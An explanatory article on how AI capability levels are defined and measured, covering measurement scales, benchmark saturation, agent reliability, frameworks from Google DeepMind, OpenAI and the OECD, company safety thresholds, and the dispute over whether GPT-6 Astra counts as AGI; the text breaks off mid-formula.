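# Measuring the capability levels of AI systems and the gaps between them

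## What a capability level is and what measuring one involves

A capability level is a named band of ability on a scale for AI systems, and a system must meet a stated condition to belong to it. One published scale runs from "emerging" to "superhuman"; another runs from "chatbot" through "agent" and "innovator" to "organization". Researchers use levels to compare systems and describe progress, and companies use them to decide when a system needs stricter safeguards. Most of these systems are large language models, which learn from very large collections of text to produce text of their own, or products built around such models. The gap between two neighbouring levels is the improvement a system at the lower level needs to meet the condition for the higher one.

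A capability level consists of an ability, a condition for having it, and a procedure that shows whether a system meets the condition. For a level called "competent at school mathematics", the ability might be solving word problems that take several steps, the condition might be answering 90% correctly, and the procedure might be a test of a thousand problems with a rule for marking them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 tests of language models, similarly describes a test as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. GSM8K doesn't define a level by itself, because someone still has to choose the score at which a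 system counts as competent.

The ability being measured is often the vaguest part of a test. About 78% of the tests in the review came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The definition of "harmlessness" is a typical example.

A measurement records what a system did on one occasion, and the evaluator has to infer the ability from that. Cognitive scientists call the ability "competence" and its expression "performance", and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to AI. A child may fail a test about other people's false beliefs because the wording of the question confuses her. A language model may fail the same test because it cannot answer in the required format, even though it gives the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one. A model may also pass a test without having the ability,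 because the questions or similar ones were in its training data. When researchers wrote new questions in the style of GSM8K, models scored significantly lower on them, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of such contamination.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports one philosophical account in which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Capability in this sense can come in degrees. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes claims that a capability is absent, partially present or robustly present, and describes a way of tying each claim to an explicit set of inputs. For example, a model might add three-digit numbers correctly almost every time but fail with thirty digits, so whether it can add depends on the length of the numbers.

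### Conditions and scales

A norm-referenced condition compares a system with a group of people, for example "better than 90% of lawyers at drafting a lease". A criterion-referenced condition requires the system to meet a stated demand, such as "drafts a lease that contains every clause on this list", regardless of who else can meet it. The distinction comes from education, where Robert Glaser introduced criterion-referenced measurement in 1963. James Popham's article *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (ASCD, 2014) explains it with a spelling test on which a pupil spells 90% of the words correctly. Under a criterion-referenced interpretation, the pupil has mastered about 90% of the 250 words that the class studied. The same score could fall at the 98th percentile or the 30th, depending on how well other pupils did. The difference is therefore in how people interpret a score, and one test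 can support both interpretations.

The choice of comparison group matters a great deal for AI systems. A system could draft leases better than 90% of all adults, most of whom have never tried, but worse than the median lawyer. Norm-referenced scores also stop being useful when nearly everyone does well. Glaser encountered this problem with teaching materials that brought almost every student close to a perfect score, so comparing students yielded no information. Popham adds that the "criterion" is properly the body of skill a test covers, not the pass mark, though a capability level needs both.

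An ordinal scale gives an order but not the size of the steps, while on an interval scale every one-unit step represents the same amount. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, gave the hardness of minerals as a classic ordinal scale and temperature in degrees centigrade as an interval scale. The Mohs scale ranks ten minerals by which of them scratches which, from talc at 1 to diamond at 10. A table in *Hard Headedness* (2014) lists measured hardness beside those ranks: 200 for topaz at rank 8, 400 for corundum at rank 9, and 1,500 for diamond at rank 10. The ranks alone don't show that the last step is more than five times as large as the one before it.

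The check is possible for minerals because engineers have other ways of measuring hardness, such as the Brinell and Vickers methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* mentions that these methods give scales with meaningful units. Some researchers argue that AI capability has no interval scale.

Percentage scores on a test often don't behave like an interval scale, although they look like one. Suppose a test has 60 tasks that take a skilled person a few minutes each and 40 that take a full day. Model A solves 40 of the short tasks and scores 40%. Model B solves all the short tasks and scores 60%. Model C solves all the short tasks and 20 of the long ones, and scores 80%. The order of the three is clear, and each is 20 points above the last. But going from B to C may have taken a much larger improvement than going from A to B, because the 20 additional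 tasks are day-long ones. *Levels of Measurement*, by Osherson and Lane, makes the same point about people who memorise a list of easy and difficult items. Going from two items to three may take only a little more memory, and going from seven to eight may take a lot more.

A plain average treats every question as equally informative (Jo and Wilson, 2025, *Position*). Item response theory, a family of statistical models from human testing, instead estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. Under these models, two systems with the same percentage can receive different ability estimates if the questions one missed separate strong test-takers from weak ones more sharply than the questions the other missed.

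### Benchmarks, saturation and construct validity

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. MMLU, a set of questions on subjects from history to genetics, was for years the benchmark that companies cited most readily. Lee (2026) traces its scores over time in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. OpenAI's GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. When the benchmark was published in 2020, the best model was GPT-3, with 43.9%. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. Leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, and the differences between them could be noise.

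A benchmark in this state is saturated, meaning that the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), an essay from a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is also saturated, as are many other reasoning tests in science, mathematics and coding. A saturated benchmark can still show that a system meets a fixed threshold, but not how far the system exceeds it.

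Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A review of benchmarks by Bean and colleagues gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score would not predict how a model does with larger numbers. A test can also require abilities other than the one it is meant to measure. About a fifth of the reviewed benchmarks required answers in a particular format, and a model that solves the problem but gets the format wrong loses the point. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only about half came with any evidence that they measured what they were supposed to. The review covers papers from leading academic conferences up to 2024, so it misses tests that companies built and released on their own.

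The lack of real-world tasks in benchmarks matters for capability levels whose conditions refer to jobs. Lee describes most benchmarks as consisting of tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. At work, one task often depends on another, people have to consult others, the goal shifts during a project, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result was good.

### Agents, harnesses and repeated attempts

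An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools towards a goal and sees the result of each. Asked to book a flight, it might search for connections, find that the cheapest one is full, choose another and pay. To do this, the model needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. Claude Code, a programming product from the AI company Anthropic, is one such harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that a test of an agent is always a test of the harness and the model working together. The level measured therefore belongs to the combination, and the same model might not reach it in a worse harness.

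Marking an agent's work is harder than marking an answer. The agent may end by saying that a flight is booked, but the test should check whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Marking rules can also be wrong about what counts as success. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 once "failed" a flight-booking problem because it found a loophole in the booking policy that, in Anthropic's judgement, gave the user a better result than the expected solution. An audit found that in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical computer tasks, an agent could fail for saving a script somewhere other than the location the marking program checked, even though the instructions had not specified where to save it. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the most likely explanation is a broken task.

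More often, a system succeeds in some attempts and fails in others. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs of the same agent on the same task can diverge early and end differently. Success is therefore a probability, and a system that "can" do a task may do it in half of its attempts. Researchers report this as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or as pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt has a 75% chance of success, pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%. For the same system, pass@k rises towards 100% as k grows, while pass^k falls towards zero.

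An average score can hide this difference. Two agents could each score 50% on a benchmark of 100 tasks, one by solving the same 50 tasks every time and the other by having an even chance of solving each task. If a level requires three successes in a row on a task, the first agent still passes 50 tasks, while the second passes about 12 or 13.

### When a gap is larger or smaller than it looks

A step to the next level can be larger than it looks because the scale does not show how large the step is, the test leaves out part of the ability, or the next level requires higher reliability.

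As the example of the three models on the mixed test illustrates, an ordinal scale gives the order of the levels but not the distances between them. Levels 2, 3 and 4 may therefore not be evenly spaced, even though their numbers are. If systems took a year to get from level 2 to level 3, the scale gives no reason to expect that reaching level 4 will take another year. Any such forecast needs other evidence.

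A system can also meet every condition in a test and still lack something that the next level needs. Epoch AI gives a small example from spring 2026, when GPQA's written science questions were already saturated. Staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then asked AI systems to find the step in the manual where each part first appeared. The best models got around 40% right. In light trials, people seemed able to do the task in well under half an hour, though Epoch AI had no firm human baseline. Anyone who inferred general reasoning ability from the saturated written tests would have underestimated how far AI systems were from also being able to reason about what they see.

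Higher reliability is easy to overlook because the task itself does not change. Take the agent with a 75% chance of success per attempt, and suppose a business will use it only if it gets three bookings in a row right nine times out of ten. If the attempts are independent, each booking must then succeed about 96.5% of the time. The agent can already book flights, but its failure rate must fall about sevenfold, from 25% to 3.5%, to meet the new condition.

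Conversely, a small measured gain can accompany a large gain in practice. One cause is saturation. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, which left later models fewer than seven points to gain. Yet they improved greatly on the measure used by the research group METR, which estimates how long a task AI systems can complete, based on the time skilled people need for it. According to Lee's account, METR put GPT-4 at about 4 minutes and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about 3 hours.

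Long chains of steps have a similar effect. If a job consists of 100 steps and a single uncorrected error ruins it, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 37% of such jobs, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes about 90%. On a test of single steps, the two systems differ by less than one percentage point.

When results are easy to check, a small gain in a low success rate can make a large difference. Suppose a user can run 50 attempts and a program can pick out any correct result. An agent that succeeds in 1% of attempts then produces at least one correct result about 39% of the time, and an agent that succeeds in 5% of attempts does so about 92% of the time. These figures assume that attempts fail independently. An agent that makes the same mistake in every run gains nothing from extra attempts, so the benefit in practice depends on how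 varied the agent's failures are.

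## Levels defined in words and assigned by judgement

The best-known scale of capability levels comes from Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Fiedel and colleagues (2023) wanted to replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) with a series of steps. AGI usually means a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks, but they compared nine existing definitions and found that these disagreed about which tasks matter and which people to compare a system with. They modelled their scale on the levels of driving automation, which engineers and regulators use to discuss progress on self-driving cars without having to agree on a single end point.

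### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

The scale sorts systems by performance, meaning how well they do a task compared with people, and by generality, meaning the range of tasks on which they reach that performance. A narrow system does one clearly limited task or set of tasks, while a general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Condition | Narrow examples | General examples, September 2023 |
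|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | online services where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
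| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

The percentiles refer to people who have the relevant skill. To judge a system's written English, an evaluator would compare it only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's overall level is the one it reaches on most tasks, even if it does better on some. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that ChatGPT and its rivals wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but were still at the Emerging level on most tasks, including mathematics and anything that depended on factual accuracy. They therefore placed these systems at Emerging overall, and described all their placements as approximate.

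People can apply such conditions loosely. For example, Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw. But most people aren't skilled at drawing, and Expert requires a system to match or beat 90% of those who are. They also thought that many users would get only Competent results, because those users did not know how to phrase requests that brought out its best work.

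Nobody could check the placements of general systems, because the framework came without a benchmark. Morris and colleagues left open which tasks should count, whether some should be compulsory, and what share a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but below 100%. Suppose a benchmark covered 100 kinds of task and a system matched the median skilled adult on 85 of them. The system would be a Competent AGI if the required share were 80%, but an Emerging one if it were 90%. To reach 90% it would need five more kinds of task, which might be the ones on which AI improves most slowly. Google DeepMind took up the choice of tasks again in a cognitive framework published in 2026.

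### How far apart the percentiles are

The step from Competent (50th percentile) to Expert (90th) is 40 percentile points, and the step from Expert to Exceptional (99th) is nine. The two steps are closer in size when measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores spread around the average. On a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve that many human test scores roughly follow, the 90th percentile lies 1.282 standard deviations above the median and the 99th lies 2.326 above it, so the first step is about 1.28 standard deviations and the second is about 1.04.

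For example, suppose skilled proofreaders catch 60 of 100 planted errors on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A system needs to catch 60 errors to be Competent, about 73 to be Expert and about 83 to be Exceptional. If the standard deviation were only 2, a system could go from Competent to Exceptional by catching five more errors. The standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another, which is a poor guide to how hard it is to improve an AI system. For instance, the errors that only the best proofreaders catch might all require knowledge of the subject, which a system could lack entirely.

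The distance from Exceptional to Superhuman depends on how many skilled people there are. If skill is normally distributed, the best of 1,000 people will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the median, and the best of a million about 4.9. The distance would then be about 0.9 standard deviations in a profession of 1,000 people and 2.5 in a profession of a million.

The step from Emerging to Competent has no stated size, because the comparison group changes from unskilled to skilled people. In everyday arithmetic the two groups may be close together. In translating contracts from Finnish, a person who knows no Finnish would score near zero, far below the median professional translator. A general system has to cross both small and large gaps like these to become Competent, which was the next level for the leading systems of 2023.

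The comparison also depends on which tools the skilled people may use. A translator with a dictionary and translation software is harder to match than one without them. Morris and colleagues left this choice open and suggested that it might differ by task. They also warned that progress between levels might not be steady, and that a system able to learn new skills might reach the next level sooner.

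### Autonomy as a separate scale

Morris and colleagues gave autonomy its own six levels, because a capable system doesn't have to act alone. At level 0, people do everything without AI. At level 1, "tool", a person controls the task and uses AI for small parts of it, such as checking grammar. At level 2, "consultant", the system does substantial work when asked, such as summarising a set of documents. At level 3, "collaborator", the person and the system share the work as equals. At level 4, "expert", the system leads the work while a person gives guidance or does parts of it. At level 5, "agent", the system is fully autonomous.

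Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy workable, but people still choose how much autonomy to allow. If a hospital used an Expert-level system only as a consultant, an evaluator who watched it answer questions would learn little about what it could do alone.

Morris and colleagues predicted that agents would probably need Exceptional AGI or better. Their agents must act as people intend without continuous oversight and consult them when necessary. Under a broader definition, in which an agent is any AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, the prediction was wrong, because companies were selling such agents before there was any agreement that even a Competent AGI existed.

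### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, put acting and thinking on a single scale. In July 2024 Bloomberg obtained a company document that defined five levels, which Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) listed as follows:

1. Chatbots: AI with conversational language
2. Reasoners: human-level problem-solving
3. Agents: systems that can take actions
4. Innovators: AI that can aid in invention
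5. Organizations: AI that can do the work of an organization

OpenAI's leaders told staff that their systems were at level 1 and "on the cusp" of level 2.

Each stage names a different kind of ability. "Chatbot" describes how people communicate with the system, while "reasoner" describes how well it solves problems compared with a person. "Agent" describes whether it acts, and "innovator" describes what its work contributes to. "Organization" describes the amount and variety of work the system can coordinate, compared with the work of possibly thousands of people instead of one. No common quantity increases from each stage to the next, so the gap between agents and innovators has no unit of measurement.

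The order of the stages is also doubtful. Bloomberg's report described the second stage as solving problems at the level of someone with a doctorate, but many people who cannot do that still run errands and manage shops. A bakery or a haulage firm can operate for decades without inventing anything. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, helps scientists make discoveries but cannot hold a conversation or act on its own. A developer could reach these abilities in a different order, or several at once.

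Axios raised a more basic objection, that AI companies may only have replaced one vague term with several others. Deciding what counts as human-level problem solving could be as hard as deciding what counts as AGI. The condition for agents is even looser, because it requires only that a system take actions. A system that books one flight in ten correctly would meet it.

These definitions are loose enough that one model could be at level 2, 3 or 4, depending on who reads them. An example is GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model, released in September 2026. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, according to *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a comparison by the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject. Astra could count as an agent if an agent only has to succeed often, but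 not if it has to succeed nine times out of ten. OpenAI also used Astra to formalise and check a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid motion. That might already make it an innovator under the condition "can aid in invention".

### The OECD's AI Capability Indicators

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, avoids mixing abilities by giving each its own scale. Its AI Capability Indicators cover nine domains, each with five levels described in words. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers all aspects of the corresponding human ability.

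The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes how a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing specialists developed the scales. Another 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024, after five years of work. The experts used formal tests where they could find suitable ones. Language and vision have decades of benchmarks, but social interaction and creativity have few, so for those two the experts relied on examples of individual systems and their own judgement. The ratings below come from the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* and describe the best systems of November 2024.

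| Domain | Rating (1–5) | What held systems back |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | weak analytical reasoning, invented facts |
| Social interaction | 2 | limited perception of social cues; language models have no body or identity |
| Problem solving | 2 | unreliable on problems described in everyday language |
| Creativity | 3 | no intentions of their own, little self-assessment |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | difficulty judging their own knowledge and using unfamiliar information |
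| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | no gradual learning from interaction with the world |
| Vision | 3 | trouble with large changes in lighting and in the objects themselves |
| Manipulation | 2 | trouble with cluttered or changing surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | unreliable on tasks with several steps and on work with people |

These ratings are nearly two years old, so they can't show what the systems of 2026 can do. The OECD promised in *From PISA to AI* to update them in early 2026, but its project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, still listed no new ratings in June 2026. The experts considered only a preview of o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and judged it still too unreliable to change the problem-solving rating.

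The OECD rated the best that the whole field had achieved in each domain, so its ratings don't describe any single system of 2024. It rated problem solving at level 2 because of specialised planning programs, which are superhuman at tasks such as logistics. It rated creativity at level 3 partly because of AlphaZero, a program that found surprising strategies in board games, while language models were typically at level 2. Two systems could also reach the same level for nearly opposite reasons. GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, reached level 2 in social interaction through its memory of past exchanges. Sony's robot dog AIBO reached the same level with a body and some social perception, but with much weaker problem-solving.

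The OECD gives two different standards for earning a level. In its overview, a system must "consistently and reliably possess most aspects" of the ability described. In its chapter on method, a rating means that AI can reproduce all aspects of the ability up to that level. The stricter standard would have lowered at least one rating, that of language models for language, from 3 to 2. The experts placed the models on the border between those levels and chose 3 because the models met most of the level 3 description.

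Reliability also affected the rating for vision. The scale's developers sampled 120 computer vision applications and put half of them at level 2, with substantial numbers at levels 1 and 3. Only three reached level 4 and none reached level 5. The OECD chose level 3 because it was the highest level at which it found robust performance. A more generous evaluator could have chosen level 4, since three applications in the sample had reached it.

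The distances between the levels are even less certain. All nine ratings are 2 or 3, which the OECD explains as an indirect result of how it built the scales. The experts put what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what remained at the upper ones. Vision and creativity can therefore both be at level 3 without being equally close to human ability. The scales are also inconsistent about the level at which AI will stop inventing facts. The knowledge scale puts this at level 5, although the metacognition scale places the ability to evaluate knowledge critically at level 3.

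Some of the OECD's full level descriptions also make the order of difficulty look questionable. For creativity, the level 3 examples include winning video games with unexpected strategies, and the level 4 examples include writing a personal and funny wedding speech, which might well be easier for a language model. For metacognition, a level 2 example is doing a customer's weekly shopping on a limited budget, with sensible replacements for out-of-stock items. A level 5 example is finding a file whose name refers to an eclipse or something similar and e-mailing it to a colleague. Someone who judged a system by the examples could give it a very different rating from someone who judged it by the general description.

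The language levels also include conditions on how developers update a system. An update may require major changes to the system's design at level 2, but not at level 4. Morris and colleagues excluded such conditions because they wanted their levels to depend on what a system can do and not on how it works.

*The OECD AI exposure measure*, a working paper from May 2026, uses the OECD's indicators to compare the abilities an occupation requires with those of AI systems in the nine domains, and combines the results into an "AI Capability Gap" index. The gaps are smallest for administrative work and routine information processing, and largest for jobs that demand judgement in context, an understanding of people, and responsibility. The index is useful for ranking occupations, but if it subtracts one level from another, it treats the steps between levels as equal in size, which the written descriptions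 don't justify.

### Danger thresholds in company safety policies

AI companies also use levels to decide when a model needs stricter safeguards. These levels are defined by the harm a model could cause or help someone else cause. Anthropic's first such policy, published in 2023, modelled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Morris and colleagues noted that the leading generative models of the time were at level 2 under that policy.

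The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automatically finding and exploiting security flaws that matter in practice. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

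Anthropic's thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known types of weapon. CB-2 covers novel weapons that could do far greater damage, and applies to better-resourced groups with expert support.

All four thresholds are criterion-referenced, meaning they specify what a model must be able to do rather than how it ranks against people. Words such as "significantly", "reasonably" and "many" still leave a lot to judgement. Evaluators also can't test the conditions directly, since nobody will let a model attack a working power grid or help an amateur make a pathogen. They use substitutes such as simulated networks, questions about laboratory work, and trials that compare people with and without a model's help. They then have to judge how far the results apply to real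 attacks.

A substitute can also become saturated. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model, reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. That score doesn't show what Astra could do against a well-defended real system.

Failure on a test is hard to interpret too, because a better harness or more attempts might have led to success. Companies therefore sometimes assign a level because they cannot rule out that a model has reached it. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model had crossed the threshold, because it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. Companies err in this direction because unnecessary safeguards cost money and annoy legitimate users, while missing safeguards could contribute to a catastrophe. But a level assigned this way shows that the company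 is no longer confident that the model is below the threshold, which may happen well before any model is above it.

OpenAI first treated a newly released model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at Critical about seven months later, in September. A model at High might break into reasonably well-defended targets, while a model at Critical breaks into many of the best-defended ones unaided. A step on a safety scale can therefore take months rather than years, even when the wording of the levels makes it look long.

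The seven months are still only a rough measure of the gap. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, so the model may not have reached the threshold, in which case OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in less than seven months. The step took longer if an earlier model had already reached High unnoticed.

### The dispute over whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

When OpenAI released Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, called it the beginning of "the AGI era" and said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then declared that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society pointed out that neither named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

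OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues thought this definition came closest to their fourth level, Exceptional AGI. They placed the view that the language models of 2023 were already AGI at their first level, Emerging AGI. Two people who both say that AGI has arrived could therefore mean systems three levels apart.

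Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president and one of the two people who put forward that view, still held it in September 2026. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that "we got AGI when we started to have language". In his view, a model that has mastered language can take on an open-ended range of tasks, and the term originally referred to this generality, not to how well the model does the tasks. By this definition Astra is AGI, but so were much weaker models several years earlier.

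Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, disagreed because of how today's systems learn. He thinks a truly intelligent system would learn and reason much better than people while having read far less. High scores on any number of tasks would not answer this objection if the model had needed to train on much of the internet to achieve them. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, tried Astra himself and found that it was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't have done alone. He also found that it lacked a creative spark.

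*AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, by the advisory firm Forrester, concluded that Astra met a definition of "competent AGI" that the firm had published 13 months earlier. Competent AGI is the first of Forrester's four stages and is not the same as Google DeepMind's Competent level, despite the similar name. Publishing the definition first counts in Forrester's favour, because it prevented the firm from fitting the definition to the model afterwards.

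The AGI Society took a broader approach and compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. These tests include making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and holding down ordinary jobs. They also include ten tasks agreed on by the AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would count success on eight as strong evidence of generality. The AGI Society found that none of the proposed tests was generally accepted, and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

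The society also raised the problem of whose abilities count. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra only formalised and verified it afterwards. An assessment of AI as a whole, like the OECD's ratings, could include the proof once independent mathematicians have accepted it, but an assessment of whether Astra is AGI can include only Astra's part of the work.

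Supporters of the claim relied heavily on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments on which Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, describes it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as a test of exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* quotes ARC Prize as saying that Astra represents meaningful progress but "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The AI researcher Toby Walsh told the magazine that the benchmark covers only one part of general intelligence, and doubted that a single test could ever cover all of it.

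Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined this kind of disagreement more systematically, using evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on capability levels, human psychological tests, or how efficiently a system learns new skills. It could not be settled under economic definitions, because they require evidence that AI can replace human labour. Aguilera Briones alone chose and scored the definitions, and describes the exercise as a demonstration that others still need to repeat.

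Most of the disagreement about Astra fits this pattern. Agüera y Arcas and Bach could accept every published score and still reach opposite verdicts, because one judges a system by how many kinds of task it can attempt and the other by how efficiently it learns. But evidence can change a verdict under a fixed definition. Aguilera Briones cites a best competition score of 24% in 2025 on an earlier ARC-AGI benchmark as evidence about learning new skills. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are much stronger evidence on the same question, and anyone who defines AGI by skill acquisition has to take them into account.

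Existing measurements aren't enough to decide whether Astra is a Competent AGI under Google DeepMind's definition. A Competent AGI must match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, but most of Astra's published results are percentages of problems solved, with no comparison to skilled people. ARC Prize did compare Astra with people, and found that it needed fewer actions than the median person in its human baseline on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. Evaluators would need comparisons like this across most kinds of cognitive work, and would have to choose the kinds of work before seeing the results.

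## Tests taken from human psychology

Psychologists have measured differences in people's mental abilities for more than a century, and their tests cover more kinds of cognitive work than a typical AI benchmark. Several research groups have therefore used psychology to list the abilities a generally intelligent system should have and to find ways to test them.

### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model and the AGI score

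The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model is the dominant classification of human mental abilities, and nearly all major intelligence tests follow it. Psychologists built it through factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. For example, if people who quickly see the rule behind a series of shapes also tend to see the rule behind a series of numbers, both tests probably draw on one ability. The model has three layers. Dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction and spatial scanning, form the bottom layer, and broad abilities, such as reasoning and processing speed, form the middle layer. General intelligence is at the top, because people who are strong in one broad ability tend to be strong in the others.

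*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the CHC model to score AI systems against a definition of AGI. It defines an AGI as a system that matches or exceeds the range and depth of a well-educated adult's mental abilities. The paper adapts the CHC abilities into ten domains worth 10 points each and divides each domain's points among narrower abilities. In mathematics, for instance, a system can earn two points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. A system that earns all 100 points meets this definition of AGI.

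| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | plan a trip that fits fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
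| Long-term memory storage | recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | copy as much of a text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's scores are uneven, with full marks in two domains and none in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information after an interaction ends. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this deficit to amnesia, because the system has to relearn the context each time, and consider it perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI. GPT-5 also earned none of the four points for avoiding invented facts, which are part of the memory retrieval score. In reasoning, it earned half the points for induction and none for adaptation.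 One adaptation task is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person has to work out the sorting rule when told only whether each choice is right.

The totals make the remaining gap look more predictable than it is. OpenAI's models gained 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. At that rate, the last 43 points would take about three and a half years. But 23 of those 43 points are in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, where GPT-5 scored no higher than GPT-4. Anyone who forecasts from the total has to assume that progress will begin in these three domains and will be as fast as it was in mathematics and reasoning.

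The score is criterion-referenced but has no fixed set of questions. Evaluators mark the tasks by hand with the best tests available, so two evaluators could give the same model different totals. A total of 100 means mastery of every domain, a stricter standard than a college degree, so it is unclear how many points an ordinary graduate would earn.

In August 2026, the website Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the project still mentioned only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% is GPT-5's score, and that model is more than a year old, so the figure doesn't show how far newer models such as GPT-6 Astra are from meeting the definition.

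### Averages and bottlenecks

An average lets strengths make up for a missing ability. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, because the domains depend on one another. In people, for example, a poor working memory limits reasoning. Similarly, in engineering, the weakest component can limit a whole complex system. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They say a system that scored 90% overall but 0% on memory storage would be functionally impaired, and they recommend publishing the score for each domain alongside the total.

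Fourati's remedy is to replace the ordinary average with a family of averages called generalized means. For n domain scores s₁ to sₙ, each between 0 and 1, the generalized mean is

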